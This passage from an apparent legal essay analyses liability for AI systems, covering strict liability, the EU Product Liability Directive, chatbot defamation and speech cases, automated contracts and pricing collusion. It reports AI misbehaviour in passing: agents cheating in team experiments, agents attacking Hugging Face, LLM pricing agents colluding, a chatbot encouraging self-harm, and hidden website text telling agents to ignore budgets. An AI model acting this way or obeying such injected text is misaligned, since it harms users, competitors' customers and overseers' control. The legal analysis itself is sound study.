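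Now suppose the sensor costs only $3 million, so leaving it out is plainly negligent. The sensor would have prevented only half the injuries, and if the injuries can't be explained, nobody can tell which half. Each victim can show only a 50% chance that the sensor would have helped, and the law requires more than 50%, so all 50 could lose even though the company was negligent.

| The company's choice | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
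|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the $15 million sensor | It was not careless and pays nothing | It pays $10 million |
| Leaves out the $3 million sensor | It was careless, but victims may be unable to prove causation | It pays $10 million |
| Installs the $3 million sensor | It was not careless, and the 25 remaining victims get nothing | It pays $5 million |

Herbosch compares uncertainty about what an AI system caused with medical negligence, where it may be unclear whether better treatment would have cured the patient. Courts in some American states compensate patients for the lost chance of recovery. If courts did the same here, each victim would get $100,000, and the total of $5 million would equal the harm the company's carelessness caused. But the House of Lords rejected this approach for a patient in Gregg v Scott (2005), so English victims could not count on it.

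For these reasons, strict liability suits developers of complex systems better than negligence does, especially when the victim never chose to deal with the system. Herbosch reaches the same conclusion on economic grounds, but would keep a more flexible, fault-based rule for the businesses that use AI agents. Their duty of care would grow with the information the developer gave them.

Strict liability might also lead a maker to withdraw a driverless car that makes the roads safer. The maker pays for every accident the car causes, but receives nothing from the strangers whose accidents it may prevent. Herbosch suggests insurance schemes or public subsidies to offset part of this cost, which is better than leaving it with the people the car hits.

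### Long supply chains and missing explanations

The robot case assumes that the family knows whom to sue. That is harder to know in the Law Commission's example, where a hospital hires a company to build a medical diagnosis system. The company adapts a large developer's general model, using data that a specialist firm helped to prepare, and a software house builds the program around the model. The system then misses a patient's illness.

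The hospital owes the patient a duty of care, but it may have used the system exactly as intended. It is less clear whether the other firms owe the patient a duty. Courts consider how close a defendant was to the victim and how much control it had, and these factors conflict here. The hospital could have stopped using the system but had little say in its design, while the data firm had no contact with the patient but may have caused the mistake.

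To find out, the patient would probably need an expensive expert, and the expert would need access to details that the companies protect as trade secrets. Even with full access, the expert might not be able to say why the system gave its answer. This favours the defendants, because in an ordinary negligence claim the patient loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

### The new Product Liability Directive

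The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, deals with many of these difficulties. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that first go on the EU market from 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product whether or not they were careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

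Software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, now counts as a product. The developer of a defective AI model inside a robot can be liable alongside the robot's maker, and the victim can recover full compensation from either. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as a manufacturer. None of them can use contract terms to limit what they owe the victim.

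The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) addresses Matthias's argument almost directly. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after the sale. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the directive, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

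A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from software, including machine-learning algorithms, within its control. The manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If continuous learning changes a product substantially, the law then treats it as a new product, which restarts the ten-year limit on claims.

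The rules do not address a model that picks up bad behaviour from other agents while its weights stay fixed, though a court might call that learning. Either way, the court must consider the foreseeable effect on a product of other products likely to be used with it, so Vaid's results could help a victim show that a developer should have tested its agents in groups.

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but three kinds of presumption make this easier:

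- A court must presume a defect if the defendant withholds evidence that it should disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Once there is a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of the defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The court must then presume it.

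The defendant can rebut any of these. A victim who relies on complexity does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes the case hard to prove.

The infant's family would do much better under these rules than in negligence. They could argue that a cleaning robot that injures an infant has obviously malfunctioned, just as a glass bottle has when it explodes in someone's hand. The maker would answer that no robot is perfect and that one that causes a single injury in 10 million tasks is as safe as anyone can expect. A court that accepted this answer would award nothing, so this liability is a little less strict than in the calculation above.

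The maker may also try the development risk defence, which excuses a defendant who proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The outcome depends on how the court describes the defect. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that this robot would mistake this infant for rubbish, but everybody knew that it might do something dangerous and unexpected. Courts should prefer the broader description, since the narrow one would let makers benefit from selling machines that nobody understands. EU countries can also exclude the defence, though new exclusions have to cover specific types of product and serve the public interest.

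### Losses the directive leaves out

Under the directive, only human beings can claim compensation, mainly for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and damage to data that they don't use for work at all. The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, which is a company. Nor would it help investors who lost money because an AI system lied to them, or someone who was refused a loan by a bank's AI system because of their race.

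The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims based on fault, including claims for some of these losses. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, which left such claims to each country's law.

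The incidents of 2026 have reopened the argument over AI liability rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal of the rules and the case for a new European approach. A week later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided over bringing the rules back, with a Green member telling colleagues, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

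The new directive does not apply in the United Kingdom, which still has its version of the 1985 rules. Those rules would let the infant's family claim without proving fault if the robot was defective, but their drafters did not have learning machines in mind. In July 2025 the Law Commission listed a review of product liability, partly covering AI, among its pending projects. The EU's presumptions would be a good starting point for the review, because they help victims with proof without making companies pay for every accident.

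### Finding where the plan went wrong

*Acting with AI*, published in June 2026, takes a different approach. Yao wants courts to study the record of what passed between a person and an AI agent, and to find the point where the agent departed from what the person had authorised. The framework borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explained joint action by the way people fit their plans together. It sorts each harmful step into one of three types:

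| Type | What happened | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The person controlled each step | The user, or the maker if the tool was defective |
| Joint planning | The person set a goal and the agent chose the means, or the agent gave advice and the person acted on it | The developer or deployer if safeguards were missing, and the user if they ignored warnings |
| Autonomous drift | The agent began pursuing something that nobody had asked for | The developer, under strict liability |

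Yao's example of drift comes from lawsuits against the chatbot company Character.AI. A companion chatbot gradually starts to encourage self-harm although its user never asked it to. Yao compares this to an employee who abandons the job to do something else.

The framework also sets a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. Under it, an agent should ask before taking a risky or irreversible step, show how sure it is of its advice, check regularly that it is still doing what the user wants, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A judge can see whether a product has these features without understanding the model inside it. If records are missing, the court can hold that against the company that should have kept them. This resembles the directive's rule on withheld evidence but would also cover financial losses.

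The framework works less well for the robot. Both possible explanations of the injury connect it to cleaning, so the case counts as joint planning, and the family would have to show that safeguards were missing. If the robot had started some activity of its own, the maker would have been strictly liable, even though the infant's injury and the maker's control over the design would have been the same. A rule that the robot should ask before doing anything risky might not have helped, because a robot that mistook an infant for rubbish would not have recognised the risk.

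Yao accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when records are unavailable, and that nobody has yet tested the framework against decided cases. The framework is most useful for dividing the cost of compensation between companies after the victim has been paid. In a team like Vaid's, a complete record could show which agent cheated first, who had labelled the cheat as accepted, and whether anyone had acted on a warning. If the agents belonged to several companies, each company would hold only part of that record and have a reason to withhold it.

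## When machines make statements and agreements

Records of what agents wrote can help a court decide who is to blame for an injury, but sometimes the words themselves are the legal wrong. A false sentence can ruin a reputation or win a sale, a promise can bind whoever makes it, and an exchange of messages between rival sellers can be a crime. Judges and legislatures developed these rules with human speakers in mind.

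Courts have found it fairly easy to attribute an AI system's words to a person or company. Rules that also depend on what the speaker knew or meant are harder to apply, because an AI system's words can take effect before any person has read them.

### The airline's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights to Toronto. The chatbot replied that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already flown. It linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

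In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline told a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Rivers (2024), understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The argument would probably have failed even if a chatbot could be a legal person, because a principal is generally responsible for what its agents tell customers in the course of their work.

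Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. That claim requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. It does not require that anyone at the airline knew the statement was wrong. Air Canada offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers still found that the airline had been careless. He saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

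The decision is well known for such a minor one. Five days later, in a message to other private-law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), described it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The decision also leaves companies a defence. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected errors quickly might not have been careless, and Moffatt would then have needed another kind of claim.

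### Google's own words

A regional court in Munich has since held Google liable for an AI system's statements without considering how careful the company had been. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. On 28 May 2026 the court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims. Google could be fined up to €250,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026).

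Search engines have usually had some protection from liability for the pages they list. In LG München I (2026), the court refused to extend this protection to Google's AI Overviews because they are Google's own content. It noted that the system wrote in its own words and made claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. The court also thought that treating the summaries as search results would leave people harmed by them without a remedy. Google argued that users could check the links, but doing so is little help when the system has invented the claim.

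Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the false claim in the German case against Google ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. German law does not require fault for an injunction of this kind, so the judges did not need to establish what anyone at Google knew. They also gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) quotes their view that an AI system's opinion is not anyone's conviction but "the result of an algorithm".

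Google is therefore liable as a speaker but gets little of the protection speakers have. This is reasonably consistent, because a publisher loses customers whether or not anybody at Google believed the accusation, while freedom of opinion mainly protects people who hold opinions. Techdirt warns that AI companies might withdraw from countries that follow the Munich court, because nobody can guarantee that a model's answers are correct. An order to stop repeating particular claims about two companies demands much less than such a guarantee, though a rule awarding damages for every false sentence would come close to requiring one. Google said in June that it would appeal.

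### When the victim has to prove what someone knew

American public figures have a harder task because they must prove actual malice. Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI in Georgia over ChatGPT's false embezzlement story, lost in May 2025. He argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT sometimes invented facts, but he had no evidence that anyone there could have known this particular answer would probably be false. The court also relied on the warnings ChatGPT had shown to the journalist who received the answer and did not believe it.

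The activist Robby Starbuck has a better chance of proving knowledge. He sued Google over 22 statements by its AI products, including claims that women had accused him of sexual assault and that he took part in the 2021 Capitol riot. Google does not contend that the statements are true. Starbuck had been complaining publicly since 2023, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the earliest of the 22 statements, which dates from 14 August.

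In July 2026, the judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026). The judge held that actual malice must be "brought home" to the people at Google responsible for the publication. It was possible that the letters had identified the false statements and reached those people, who then did nothing. At this stage, Delaware judges ask only whether a claim could conceivably succeed, so Starbuck still has to prove all of this.

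Part of Starbuck's evidence is the chatbot's output, which he alleges included admissions that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that he could not accuse the system of constant fabrication and then rely on its admissions. Adams let the allegations stand because they might be true. A model that generates a false criminal conviction can just as easily generate a false user count, so a trial court should give the admissions almost no weight unless Google's records support them.

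If courts follow Walters, knowing that a system sometimes invents things will not amount to actual malice, but ignoring a complaint about a particular falsehood might. Public figures would then have little protection until they found and reported the falsehood themselves. Ayres and Balkin's standard of reasonable care would protect them even before they reported it.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

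Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024, alleging that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, to take his own life. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, under the First Amendment, which limits the power of American governments and courts to penalise speech.

The company relied on its users' rights, so it did not have to show that a chatbot has rights or opinions. A reader can have an interest in a pamphlet regardless of who wrote it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that the judge, Anne Conway, recognised Justice Antonin Scalia's point that the First Amendment refers to "speech" and not to speakers.

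Conway let the company assert its users' rights, but required it to show that the output was speech. She found that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model qualify. In her order of 21 May 2025, she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage", as Payne (2025) reported in *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. The order let the lawsuit proceed without deciding whether chatbot output is protected. According to MLex, a legal news service, she left that question to be decided on the evidence.

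TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued that model outputs are not speech because they lack human intent and come from statistical methods. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, took the opposite side in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that the order overlooked other people whose rights were at stake and the expressive side of the models.

Whether a human intended a statement is a poor test of whether restricting it is censorship. A government that banned chatbots from discussing an election would restrict what citizens could learn, even if no person had intended any of the chatbots' sentences. A court could protect users from such censorship by treating chatbot output as speech, and still allow a claim that a company carelessly designed a companion chatbot for children.

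The case settled before a higher court could decide the question. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the suit for good cause. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agreement "in principle" covered several similar suits. The argument has moved to other cases, including one described in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, brought by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband.

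### How a machine binds its user

Contract law adapted to machines long before chatbots existed. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English case about a car park with an automatic ticket machine, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by using it. The owner doesn't need to know that a particular customer exists.

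Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. Despite the name, the Act treats these programs as tools. Its drafters expected that some would one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" to reflect those abilities.

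These rules work because contract law relies largely on appearances, and someone who connects a system to a market and lets it place orders appears willing to make the resulting trades. In the summer of 2026, a US appeals court applied similar reasoning to hacking law, ruling that the one who "accesses" a computer is a person, not the AI agent, though Techdirt observes that it is hard to decide which person.

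In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that states can enact. It confirms that automated contracts are valid, including those written in computer code. It also attributes a system's actions to whichever party the contracting parties agreed on or, if they made no such agreement, to the person who used the system to perform them. That person cannot disclaim the actions merely because the result was unexpected.

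Under the Model Law, however, the other side may not rely on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that.

Suppose a traveller gives an AI agent a budget of £800 for a hotel and the agent books a suite for £2,000. If the hotel had no reason to suspect an error, the traveller has to pay and can only make a claim against the agent's developer. If the hotel had hidden text on its website telling visiting AI agents to ignore their budgets, it could not hold the traveller to the booking. The same provision would apply to the customer who, in December 2023, coaxed a Californian car dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a new Chevrolet for one dollar, because the dealer did not expect the chatbot to make that offer and the customer plainly knew that.

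### Looking for the programmer's knowledge

When both sides are machines, a court applying the phrase "knew or should have known" must decide whose knowledge counts. Singapore's highest court had to do this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set prices automatically. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the market data behind most of the orders to trade ether for bitcoin, and those orders disappeared. B2C2's program was designed to quote a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether when it lacked data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine's software meanwhile calculated that some customers' loans no longer had enough collateral, and bought ether for those customers at the best price available, which was B2C2's.

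B2C2 sold about 309 ether. At the market price they were worth

309 × 0.04 ≈ 12 bitcoin,

but B2C2 received about 3,092, roughly 250 times as much. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, because the exchange's terms said that completed trades were irreversible.

Quoine replied that the trades were void for mistake. In Singapore, as in England, a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about an important term and the other side knew it. But no person at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened. The majority therefore considered what the man who wrote B2C2's program knew from the time he wrote it until the contracts formed. They asked whether he had known that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to profit from that.

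The programmer had chosen the price as a safeguard against missing data and had not foreseen the failure at Quoine. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract by four votes to one. The majority also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange worked, not about a term of the contract, so the outcome did not depend only on what the programmer had foreseen.

Looking to the programmer made sense because B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same output. The trial judge had compared such programs to a kitchen blender and left open how the law should treat a system with something like a mind of its own.

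### When no programmer chose the terms

Suppose B2C2 had used an AI agent based on a language model and told it to trade profitably. The agent detects that the other orders have vanished, writes in its notes that the exchange must be broken, and offers to sell ether at 10 bitcoin each. Nobody at B2C2 chose that price. The model's developer may never have heard of the exchange, and the employee who wrote the instruction did not know what terms the agent would offer.

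Under the majority's test, the mistaken customers would probably lose again, since no human knew of a mistake or planned to exploit one. That is a bad result, because this agent did what the law forbids a human trader to do. The test would reward companies for using agents that are good at finding other people's errors, provided their staff don't monitor what the agents do.

A court could treat the agent's notes as the company's knowledge. This would cover the agent in the example, but the Anthropic break-ins showed that a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what it has registered. Developers could also train agents to write less down.

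The dissenting judge, Lord Mance, offered a better solution. He thought the law should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades, and that any such trader would at once have seen a fundamental error. A court can apply this test even when there is no programmer whose thoughts or notes it could examine. The test would create some uncertainty, since a company could not be sure of keeping an unusually good bargain. Limiting it to prices that nobody in the market could take seriously, such as 250 times the going rate, would keep that uncertainty small. The UNCITRAL provision could lead to the same result if judges read "should have known" in Lord Mance's way, but they could also read it as the Singapore majority would have done.

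### Two pricing agents

Some agreements are illegal even when the parties clearly intended them. The Law Commission imagines two competitors whose AI agents collude on price without either company knowing.

High prices alone are not an offence under competition law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. There must be an agreement between rivals or, in Europe, at least some contact that replaces competition with cooperation. A petrol station that sees its neighbour's price and matches it breaks no law. Courts cannot sensibly order a business to ignore its rivals, and if they punished high prices alone, they would have to decide what every product ought to cost.

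The trouble is that sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to. Suppose two shops each earn £100 a week at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns £130 for a week, after which the rival responds and both earn £70. Over four weeks, undercutting brings in

130 + 3 × 70 = £340,

compared with £400 for leaving the price alone. A patient seller that expects its rival to react will not undercut, even if the two have never exchanged a word. Economists call this tacit collusion. Human managers do it legally, but it tends to break down when there are many sellers or when prices are hard to follow. Software that checks every rival's price each minute could make it much more common.

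The Law Commission's example covers two different situations. If the agents message each other and settle on a price, a court has something that looks like an agreement and only needs to decide whom to attribute it to. European law already has suitable rules for this. A company is liable when an employee joins a cartel, even without the managers' knowledge. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can also answer for an outside contractor's collusion if it directed the contractor, if it knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. A court could apply this last test to a pricing agent with little difficulty. The message board of July 2026 makes it hard to argue that nobody could foresee agents finding a way to communicate.

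If the agents only learn not to undercut each other, there is no agreement to attribute to anyone. Two human managers who behaved the same way would also escape liability, so this gap does not arise from the machines' lack of a mind.

### Experiments with language models

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested silent collusion by having two GPT-4-based agents set prices for rival products in a simulated market. Each agent saw past prices and its own results and could leave notes for its next turn, but the two could not communicate. Nobody told them to collude, yet they quickly reached prices above the competitive level, which benefited both sellers.

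Small changes in the instructions affected prices considerably. All the agents were told to maximise long-run profit. Some were also told not to do anything to undermine profitability, and others that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level in both cases, but higher with the first wording. The agents' written plans, and further tests in which the researchers altered those plans, suggested that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war.

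*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), by Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, found that letting seller agents message each other in a simulated auction made them collude more. Their tendency to collude varied between models, and also changed with oversight and pressure from authority figures.

These studies show that a company can get collusive prices from a harmless-looking instruction. They cannot show how much collusion is happening in shops today, because they used models that are now several generations old, in markets far simpler than real ones. A regulator could ask the company to run its agent against copies of itself before launch and, if prices rose, to explain the wording of the instruction. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, restricts pricing algorithms that competitors share, but it is unclear whether two rivals that rent the same language model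 count as sharing a pricing algorithm.

### Where a missing state of mind matters

Several of these rules work just as well when no person has read the words. Others give one side an advantage because nobody has.

| Claim | State of mind that matters | If nobody read the words |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation, as in Moffatt | None, only a lack of reasonable care | The claim can succeed |
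| German injunction against a false statement | None | The claim can succeed |
| Enforcing an automated contract | None beyond choosing to use the system | The contract binds the user |
| Escaping a contract because of a mistake | The other side knew of the mistake | The mistaken party may have to pay |
| Defamation of an American public figure | Someone responsible knew the statement was false or was reckless about it | The claim fails unless earlier warnings prove knowledge or recklessness |
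| Fraud | Someone knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true | The claim usually fails |

Tacit collusion is missing from the table because the obstacle there is the lack of an agreement.

A legislature can fix many of the remaining cases by changing who has to prove what. Under England's Misrepresentation Act 1967, a person who signs a contract because of the other party's false statement can claim damages without proving dishonesty. The other party avoids liability only by proving that it reasonably believed the statement until the contract was made. A company whose AI system writes to investors without supervision would struggle to prove this, because nobody at the company would have read the statement, so nobody could have believed it. That lack of a human state of mind may protect the company from a criminal conviction, but it would count against the company if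 the investors sued.

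## Can law written now prepare for later systems?

Parliament had human sellers in mind when it passed the Misrepresentation Act in 1967, yet the Act still applies sensibly when an AI system writes the sales letter. By contrast, the test that Singapore's judges applied to mistaken contracts in 2020 already works badly for AI agents that choose their own contract terms. Legislatures want their new AI laws to last as well as the 1967 Act, but they cannot foresee the systems those laws will have to cover.

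### Acting early or waiting

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the general problem, which scholars now call Collingridge's dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst thing about motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

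The main argument for acting early is that some harm is irreversible. A court can make a company pay for leaking a customer list, but no award would repair the disasters that Russell wants to prevent through licensing and a ban on some agents. Waiting also makes industries harder to change. If hospitals and banks spend ten years building their work around agents that keep no usable records, a later law requiring records will force them to replace those agents.

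Delay also gives jurisdictions time to adopt conflicting laws on AI, which Alexander and colleagues expect them to do. This divergence has begun within the United States, where Delaware is drafting a law for companies run by AI agents while other states have passed statutes denying AI personhood. The Law Commission adds that legal uncertainty can make insurance hard to get, which may stop useful projects or leave victims uncompensated.

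However, forecasts of technology are often wrong, and a legal definition based on a bad forecast can stay in force after the forecast has failed. Even the meaning of "AI" keeps changing. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". Courts largely avoid this problem because they decide each dispute on its own facts. For example, the tribunal that made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake did not need to define AI.

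But courts can answer only the questions litigants bring them. The parties to the lawsuit over whether a chatbot's output is speech settled before an appeal court could decide. Courts also usually can't act until somebody has been hurt.

Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which is more useful than a general preference for early or late law. By this standard, refusing personhood to AI systems early is much less risky than granting it early. A state that has refused it can repeal the statute without taking anything away from anyone. To reverse a grant, the state would have to unwind the systems' contracts and debts, and if it had recognised their legal identity, it would have given them rights it could not freely withdraw.

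### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

The best-known attempt to plan for later machines is the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution that asked the European Commission to propose legislation on robots and AI for the next 10 to 15 years. It listed six options for the Commission to explore, five of which concerned compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for those who paid into a fund, and a register linking each robot to its fund. This is much less than the call for robot personhood that people often remember.

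The sixth option was to create, "in the long run", a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for the damage they caused. The resolution also noted that, for now, responsibility had to lie with a human. According to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019), Mady Delvaux, who led the work in Parliament, said she wanted to start a discussion about liability and was not presenting electronic personhood as the best solution.

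In April 2018, more than 150 experts called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" in an open letter to the Commission (Euronews, 2018). They thought Parliament had overrated what robots could do. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quotes their complaint that the resolution showed "a superficial understanding" of robots' unpredictability and capacity to learn.

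The letter also argued that neither existing model of personhood would fit robots. Personhood like that of humans might give them human rights, which the letter said would contradict the European Convention on Human Rights. The RENFORCE Blog (2018) suggests that the signatories were partly worried about robots' rights restricting those of humans. The letter objected to personhood like that of companies because it would require humans to represent and direct the robots.

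The idea soon lost official support. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report the Commission had asked for, found electronic personhood unnecessary because the law could attribute the harm to existing persons. Chesterman's *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020) argued that scholars often overstate the gaps in accountability, and that companies would have a reason to shift risk onto electronic persons. Parliament then changed its position in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), which states that AI systems do not need legal personality because someone has nearly always built, deployed or interfered with them.

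*Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, a blog post from the Brussels university VUB, argues that Parliament was wrong to reject legal personality for AI and was merely patching the old framework. Patching is a fair description of what followed, since the EU rewrote its Product Liability Directive and left most other claims to national law.

The experts' legal objections have held up better than their doubts about the technology. AI agents now plan over long periods, pick up habits from each other and surprise the people who built them. Even so, Hugging Face did not need the agents to be electronic persons in order to hold someone responsible in July 2026, because everyone knew which company was running them.

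Parliament's forecast went wrong in a less famous part of the resolution, its definition of a smart robot. The definition required "at least a minor physical support" but made learning from experience optional. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned a great deal but had no bodies, so a law that copied the definition would not have covered them unless a court counted OpenAI's servers as their physical support.

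The resolution's plainer proposals lasted better. It called for advanced robots to carry a "black box" recording what they did and the logic behind it. The Expert Group developed this into a rule that missing records should count against the company, and the new directive on defective products has a similar one.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The United Kingdom planned for only one kind of machine. Its law reform bodies began reviewing the law on self-driving vehicles in 2018, and Parliament passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* before any company ran a driverless taxi service in the country. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if someone designed or adapted it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The Act then divides up what used to be the driver's responsibilities:

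| Role | What they answer for |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer | How the vehicle drives itself |
| User-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who could take the controls | Insurance, seatbelts for children, secure loads, parking and tolls, and taking over when the vehicle asks |
| Licensed operator, for journeys with no user-in-charge | Knowing where the vehicles are, maintaining and insuring them, and overseeing the service |

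Suppose a car that is driving itself runs a red light and injures a cyclist. The user-in-charge commits no driving offence unless they ignored a request to take over. The cyclist claims from the car's insurer, which must pay under a 2018 Act even if nobody was careless, and the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The regulator can fine the self-driving entity or suspend its authorisation. Separate inspectors investigate the crash to help prevent future ones, without assigning blame.

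According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, if these companies break the rules, ministers can also order them to compensate road users, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance". Nobody has to decide what the car intended. The Act's main offences for companies concern withholding safety information from the regulator or giving it false safety information, so a prosecutor looks at what people at the company knew and disclosed.

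Most of this is not yet in operation. The government cannot authorise a vehicle until a statement of safety principles is in force. Lightwood (2026), the responsible minister, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that it would receive the statement in 2027. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

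One part of the Act came into force on 15 May 2026 and lets companies apply for permits to carry passengers, with or without a driver. When Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service on 3 September, they used the older private hire rules instead. A licensed driver sits in every car and is legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software drives. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process.

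The Act is good evidence that legislators can assign responsibility before a technology is common, but no crash has tested whether the arrangement works. Britain could also learn from a technology that already existed elsewhere, which people writing laws for future AI will often be unable to do. Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) notes that robotaxis already operate in many American cities.

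Cars also have an obvious standard of comparison, the human driver. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the safety principles, proposes that self-driving vehicles should be as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Companies argued that nobody could measure a higher standard.

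A legal standard fixed at the level of a careful human driver may become too low as machines improve. Suppose a careful human injures someone once every 10 million miles, the best self-driving system once every 50 million, and a cheaper rival once every 12 million. The rival meets the standard, although it injures people about four times as often as the best system available.

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed a standard that would not need amending when machines began to outperform humans. If a business used an autonomous system in place of a human helper, courts would at first compare the system with a human. Once such systems did better than humans, courts would compare it with other systems that the business could have been expected to use. The standard is harder to apply to an agent doing work that no human does, such as coordinating hundreds of copies of itself.

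### The EU's AI Act

The EU tried something more ambitious, a single law for nearly all AI. Its AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs. Without the word "may", the definition would exclude most language models, because their weights are fixed after release.

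The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, defined AI by a list of programming techniques. Legislators replaced the list with a description of what AI systems do, similar to one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that the Law Commission also uses. Such a description is less likely to go out of date when engineers invent a new technique.

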